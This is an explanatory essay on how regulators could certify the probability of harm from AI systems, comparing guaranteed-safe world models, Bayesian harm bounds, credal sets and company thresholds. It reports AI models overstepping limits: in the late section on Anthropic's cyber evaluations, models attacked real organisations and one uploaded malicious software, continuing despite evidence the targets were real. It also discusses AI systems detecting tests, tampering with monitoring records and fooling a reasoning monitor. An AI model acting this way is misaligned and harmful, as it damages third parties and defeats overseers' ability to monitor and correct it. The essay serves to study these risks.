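EASA's bounds for machine-learned components concern errors on single inputs, but some AI researchers want developers to show that a whole system is very unlikely to cause harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes aviation and nuclear power as his models. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he imagined an aviation industry that had bred giant birds instead of building aircraft. The FAA would not certify the birds, because in tests they ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. He argued that AI companies have also chosen a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements, and that this is the companies' problem and no reason to relax the rules.

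A certified probability of AI harm could take the form of an AI harm certificate, which states that the probability of a specified harm is below a given bound, conditional on a world model. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system and its surroundings behave.

### A proof inside a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the most general proposal. Russell was one of the 17 authors. They note that aircraft and nuclear plants must pass exceptionally rigorous certification, and argue that AI systems that are at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. Their scheme has three parts:

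- The world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the system against the specification inside the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

For a self-driving car, the specification would include rules for avoiding collisions, and the world model would cover other drivers, the road and the weather. Monitors in the car would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and hand control to a backup system if they did not.

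Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. They mention that society could, for example, set a yearly limit on the number of accidents of each size, which would in effect turn Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve into a requirement.

A proof of this kind applies to the real world only as far as the world model is right. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises this objection. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that the verifier can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe inside it will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

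$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

At one step per second, or about 32 million steps a year, the formula requires an ε of about 3×10⁻¹⁴ to keep the risk from model errors below 10⁻⁶ per year. Nobody could measure an error rate that low, so the figure would have to come from expert judgement or another model. The result is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not justify a very small number.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model adequately. But a proof of safety has to cover every route, not just the one a plan needs to work.

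The approach looks more practical for narrow tasks. One example from the proposal is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could define the forbidden outputs without modelling society, though someone would still have to choose the pathogens. For more general systems, Bengio, who co-authored the proposal, and his colleagues described it as an open question whether and how anyone could carry out the programme.

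### A bound on each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for the verifier. It would estimate the probability of harm from each action just before the AI takes it, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

They explain the idea with a committee whose members each have a theory of the world that fits the data. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the majority may outweigh the one member who correctly predicts harm. If it uses the most pessimistic prediction, the estimate cannot be too low, but one member with an absurd theory could block everything.

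The method therefore drops theories that are too implausible. It ranks the theories by their current weight, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

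where P(true theory) is the weight that the true theory had before any data arrived. The true theory must therefore be on the list from the start. The Lewis Committee thought it too hard in practice to draw up a complete list of models for a reactor, and the world around a general-purpose AI system is much harder to describe.

The chance δ that the bound fails must also be tiny, because a method with a 1 percent chance of failing cannot support a certificate that total risk is below 10⁻⁶. If δ is 10⁻⁶ and the true theory has an initial weight of one in 1,000, α must be below 10⁻⁹, so the method must keep even theories that look extremely unlikely.

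Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an AI agent chose one of ten options and received a random reward. If the reward was above a threshold, the game "exploded" and ended. The agent did not know how the options produced rewards but could learn from each result. Over 10,000 games, a very small α made the method reject almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, explosions were frequent, and the method usually underestimated the danger of options that exploded half the time. Averaging over the theories avoided every explosion when the permitted risk was low enough.

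Even a safeguard that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent per action. Twenty-five actions at that limit give a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. Risk also accumulates under much smaller limits. If an AI system takes 10 million actions a year, and each has a 10⁻⁹ probability of harm, the chance of at least one harm that year is about 1 percent.

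The updated paper lists Bengio and three co-authors at the research organisation LawZero. It still leaves open how to calculate the bounds fast enough for real systems, how to avoid blocking too many harmless actions, and how to stop an AI from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

### Three world models and one limit

Suppose an assessor considers three world models for one deployment of an AI system. All the numbers are invented.

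| World model | Weight | Probability of harm per year | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls work | 0.98 | 10⁻⁷ | 9.8×10⁻⁸ |
| The controls sometimes fail | 0.0199 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0×10⁻⁶ |
| The system evades the controls | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.0×10⁻⁵ |

The mean is the total of the last column, the same weighted average that the Lewis Committee recommended. If the regulator's limit is 10⁻⁶ per year, the result depends on how the assessor summarises the three models:

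| Summary | Probability of harm per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10⁻⁷ | Meets the limit by a factor of 10 |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻⁷ | Meets the limit by a factor of 10 |
| Mean | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | Misses it by a factor of 12 |
| Worst case | 0.1 | Misses it by a factor of 100,000 |

The assessor could truthfully claim 98 percent confidence that the risk is one-tenth of the limit. The NRC's reasons for using means apply here too, because the public is exposed to the unlikely models as well as the likely one. But 83 percent of the mean comes from a model with a weight of one in 10,000. If the assessor had given that model a weight of one in 1,000, the mean would have been 10⁻⁴. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show which weight is right.

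Bengio and colleagues' method has the same problem. When α is 0.05, it keeps only the first model, and the bound is 10⁻⁷. When α is 0.01, it also keeps the second, and the bound rises to 10⁻⁴. When α is 0.00001, it keeps all three, and the bound rises to 0.1.

Experience could lower the mean a great deal if the deployments are independent. If 100 of them run for a year without harm, the third model becomes almost impossible, because that record had a chance of about 1 in 38,000 under that model. The mean then falls to 2.1×10⁻⁶. It falls below the limit after about 8,000 harmless deployment-years. An AI company with many customers could accumulate that many in days, whereas 100 reactors would need 80 years.

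But if all the copies in the third model evade their controls together, in response to the same event, a year without harm counts as a single trial, however many copies are running. That year reduces the third model's weight by only a tenth, and the mean is still 1.1×10⁻⁵.

### When nobody can defend a single set of weights

An assessor who cannot justify exact weights can use a credal set, the collection of all probability distributions the assessor considers admissible. For instance, reviewers might agree only that the third model's weight is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, with the first model's weight adjusted so that the weights sum to one. The mean is then between 3.1×10⁻⁶ and 1.0×10⁻⁴.

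No admissible distribution meets the limit of 10⁻⁶, so the reviewers can reject the system without settling their disagreement. If the limit were 10⁻⁵, only some distributions would meet it. The regulator would then need a rule, such as requiring the highest admissible mean to be below the limit.

This rule is less extreme than the worst-case rule, which would reject the system however small the third model's weight was. But the two rules become the same if the credal set includes every possible weight. The size of the set is therefore another judgement that a developer could make in its own favour. A credal set also does not account for a fourth world model that nobody has thought of.

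Dalrymple and colleagues allow for sets of world models as well as distributions, partly because people are hard to predict. The model would list the ways a person might behave without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier would check that the system was safe in every case. This works if the list is short, but if it includes people deliberately misusing the system, few systems may pass.

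### Risk estimates without failure records

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to adapt the methods of nuclear risk assessment to AI. It points out that engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but cannot divide a neural network into such parts. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. The method therefore has assessors trace how an AI's abilities could lead to harm, place the likelihood and severity in broad bands such as orders of magnitude, and write down every assumption.

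Giving a band is more honest than giving a precise figure, but a regulator who is told the probability is "between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵" cannot tell whether the system meets a limit of 3×10⁻⁶.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and took inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study. It found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, although the European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. It calls Wisakanto and colleagues' approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote the paper.

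They also compared two newer proposals, one built on scenarios and the other on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how the probability of each event depends on others. A Bayesian network can explicitly represent, for instance, that a cyberattacker can steal data only after breaking into the computer system. Analysts can update the diagram after a test or an incident, but they still need experts to supply many of the probabilities, and experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated ones.

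### Company thresholds

AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as a level of hacking skill at which the company must add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this practice with aviation's 10⁻⁹ and Britain's limits for nuclear sites, which state how likely a harm may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0 percent on whether it stated its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. The company had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not given a probability for any specific risk.

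*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe a model's abilities, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm. A model could therefore cross one of OpenAI's thresholds without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold and dropped the category in February 2026.

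They propose putting thresholds for misuse into a common unit, the expected harm per year:

$$E = N \times P \times h$$

The expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempted attacks per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 percent, the expected harm rises to $300 million a year, an increase of $200 million due to AI.

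The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that is 1 for a model open to the public through the company's servers. The factor is lower if only approved customers have access, and it can be higher if anybody can download the model and remove its safeguards. In the example, the added harm is $20 million with a factor of 0.1 and $400 million with a factor of 2.

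Anterola and colleagues present their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrations. Even the present cost of cybercrime is very uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Not proposing one makes their method more credible, but it leaves one of the gravest risks without a numerical threshold.

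Expected harm also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one disaster, as Kaplan and Garrick complained. The California and New York laws that Anterola and colleagues cite define catastrophic risks by size: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A certificate would need to state a threshold like this and a limit on how often harm may exceed it.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) attributes part of the confusion to the lack of a socially accepted risk tolerance for AI. Without one, developers can use safety engineering terms for thresholds that nobody can verify. The NRC publicly debated its goals for seven years, and no comparable process has produced a figure for AI.

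### Figures borrowed from reactors and bombs

At a 2026 summit in Delhi, Russell urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, NDTV reported. He had suggested figures in a 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of human extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

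The meltdown figure is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, so existing reactors have not had to meet it. The comparison also needs a time period, but the article gives none for the 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe from AI that it quotes from company leaders. Russell's ratios fit a risk of 0.1 percent per year, or roughly 10 percent over a century. If the same 10 percent applied to the next decade, the ratios would be ten times larger. His conclusion that the risk is far above any industrial target holds in both cases, but only if the leaders' guesses are roughly right.

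The physicist Max Tegmark, another co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which uses the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he and his colleagues approved the first nuclear test after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3×10⁻⁵. PC Gamer quotes Tegmark as saying that companies need to calculate the Compton constant, and that it is not enough to say "we feel good about it".

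The paper notes that the constant covers a single occasion. If the risk recurs, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially. At 3×10⁻⁵ per day, the chance of losing control within ten years is about 10 percent. The bomb was different because physics determined whether the atmosphere would ignite, so the first test removed most of the doubt about later tests of the same kind. One safe AI system is much weaker evidence that the next, which may be more capable, will also be safe.

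### How far AI resembles a reactor or an aircraft

In some ways, a calculated rate is harder to support for AI than for reactors or aircraft. Copies of a model share the same faults, as copies of any program do. A company may retrain the model within months, and the old failure rate may then no longer apply. A model that can detect testing may behave differently in service. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals, but a certificate for a capable AI would have to account for the possibility that the system itself works against its controls.

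Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system records harm. The two theories agree as long as the records are accurate. If the AI tampers with the records, the data will favour the second theory, and the estimated risk will fall as the real danger rises. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering itself as a harm, so that the AI avoids the first instance of it.

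Other differences make AI easier to study. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, while a reactor test takes place on one expensive machine. The developer can also keep a complete record of what the model wrote and did, return to any point in it, change one fact and run the model again, which nobody could do with the battery that burned at Boston.

A test record without failures supports only a limited claim, even when the tests are easy to run. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. Under the usual Poisson model, the record supports that claim with only 63 percent confidence, and 95 percent confidence would require about three million miles without a failure. A developer can collect such a record quickly in simulation, but the result applies to real roads only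 if the simulation is realistic.

### The tests that were not cut off from the internet

Four incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show the value of records and the danger of a wrong assumption. In cybersecurity tests, the models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

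Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. Its September 2026 assessment added a fourth, which the company had missed because its first search left out some of the tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first scan flagged, and the search found no other incident as serious.

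The records alone don't give a failure rate, because the rate depends on what counts as exposure. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work. The original search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic believed might have had internet access. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000, which is about 2,500 times higher. One incident consisted of four runs against the same target, so the seven runs involved are not seven independent events. The same outside company had built all the tests.

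A certificate for these tests would probably have assumed that they were isolated. Inside that world model the probability of attacking a real company is zero, and no amount of testing within the model would have revealed the mistake. To include the possibility, an assessor would need

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{isolation fails}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{isolation fails})$$

The second factor was high for some models. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic later simulated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The rate measured on Mythos 5 would therefore have been almost three times too high for the newer models.

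Replaying the records also led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as the models' written reasoning suggested. It then returned Mythos 5 to various points in the incident and gave it clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a way that justified continuing.

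These experiments are much better evidence than the model's own account, but they do not establish how it would behave in other real situations. In the recreated tests, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

The incidents also included a possible common-cause failure. When Anthropic checked its new monitors against the attacks, those that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Another type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to the false result that nothing was real. Multiplying the chance that the model misbehaves by the average chance that this monitor fails would have underestimated the risk of both happening together, since the same faulty reasoning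 can cause both.

### A low-risk claim without a number

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Readers could take this to mean one in 100 or one in a million. No single incident could contradict this estimate, because it does not imply how many incidents to expect.

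METR (2026), an outside evaluation group, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR had access to unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Given this verdict, a regulator asked to certify the claim would have to treat it as unproven until Anthropic made a better case. The claim could still be true despite the weak argument for it, so the verdict does not show that the risk was high. METR updated its review and published both versions, with an appendix on the differences.

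Even a well-supported claim of this kind would soon be out of date, because it covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic would need a new argument for any more capable successor.

### Filling in the certificate

The three most mathematical proposals answer the regulators' old questions differently:

| | Dalrymple and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
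| Exposure | Depends on the specification | One action | One year |
| What the number covers | A system in a modelled environment | An AI agent at the moment it acts | A model under one form of release |
| Treatment of uncertainty | One world model, a set or a distribution | Highest risk among the plausible theories | Expected harm |
| Main assumption | The model covers all relevant effects | The true theory is on the list | The attack figures are realistic |
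| Status of the limit | A standard for society to set | A threshold for blocking an action | A common minimum for companies, with no enforcement yet |
| Response to new evidence | Monitors can trigger a backup system | The theories' weights change | Analysts revise the inputs |

An invented example of a complete certificate might read: "During 2027, all copies of version 4 that run on the company's servers have a combined probability below 10⁻⁵ of causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This is the mean over the attached world models. It assumes that nobody retrains the model and that no copy can reach the open internet."

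The words "all copies" and "combined" are needed because a limit of 10⁻⁶ per deployment would allow an average of one disaster a year among a million deployments. The version number prevents the company from applying the result to a retrained model. Attaching the world models and their weights lets reviewers see how much of the mean depends on a possibility that somebody considered very unlikely.

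The certificate should also state who checks each assumption and how often. In the Anthropic incidents, a simple test of whether the computers could reach an outside website might have helped more than a better estimate of the models' behaviour. If a check fails, the stated probability no longer applies, and the certificate should lapse until someone calculates a new probability.

A regulator would have to decide whether the limit was a legal requirement or a benchmark, and what would happen to a system that exceeded it. The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX when it forecast 15 more crashes, partly because no rule linked the forecast to an action. An AI regulator could decide in advance to suspend permission to operate after certain events, such as an unauthorised intrusion into a real system.

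Such events matter because the certified harm should be too rare to observe. Suppose, in the earlier example, the world model in which the system evades its controls gives a 50 percent chance of at least one intrusion in a year, while the other two give 0.1 percent. If an intrusion happens, that model's weight rises from one in 10,000 to nearly 5 percent. The mean probability of the certified harm rises from 1.2×10⁻⁵ to about 5×10⁻³, roughly 400 times higher, before anyone has been hurt. The developer can make this calculation only if the world models predict intrusions as well as disasters, so the certificate should include those predictions from the start.
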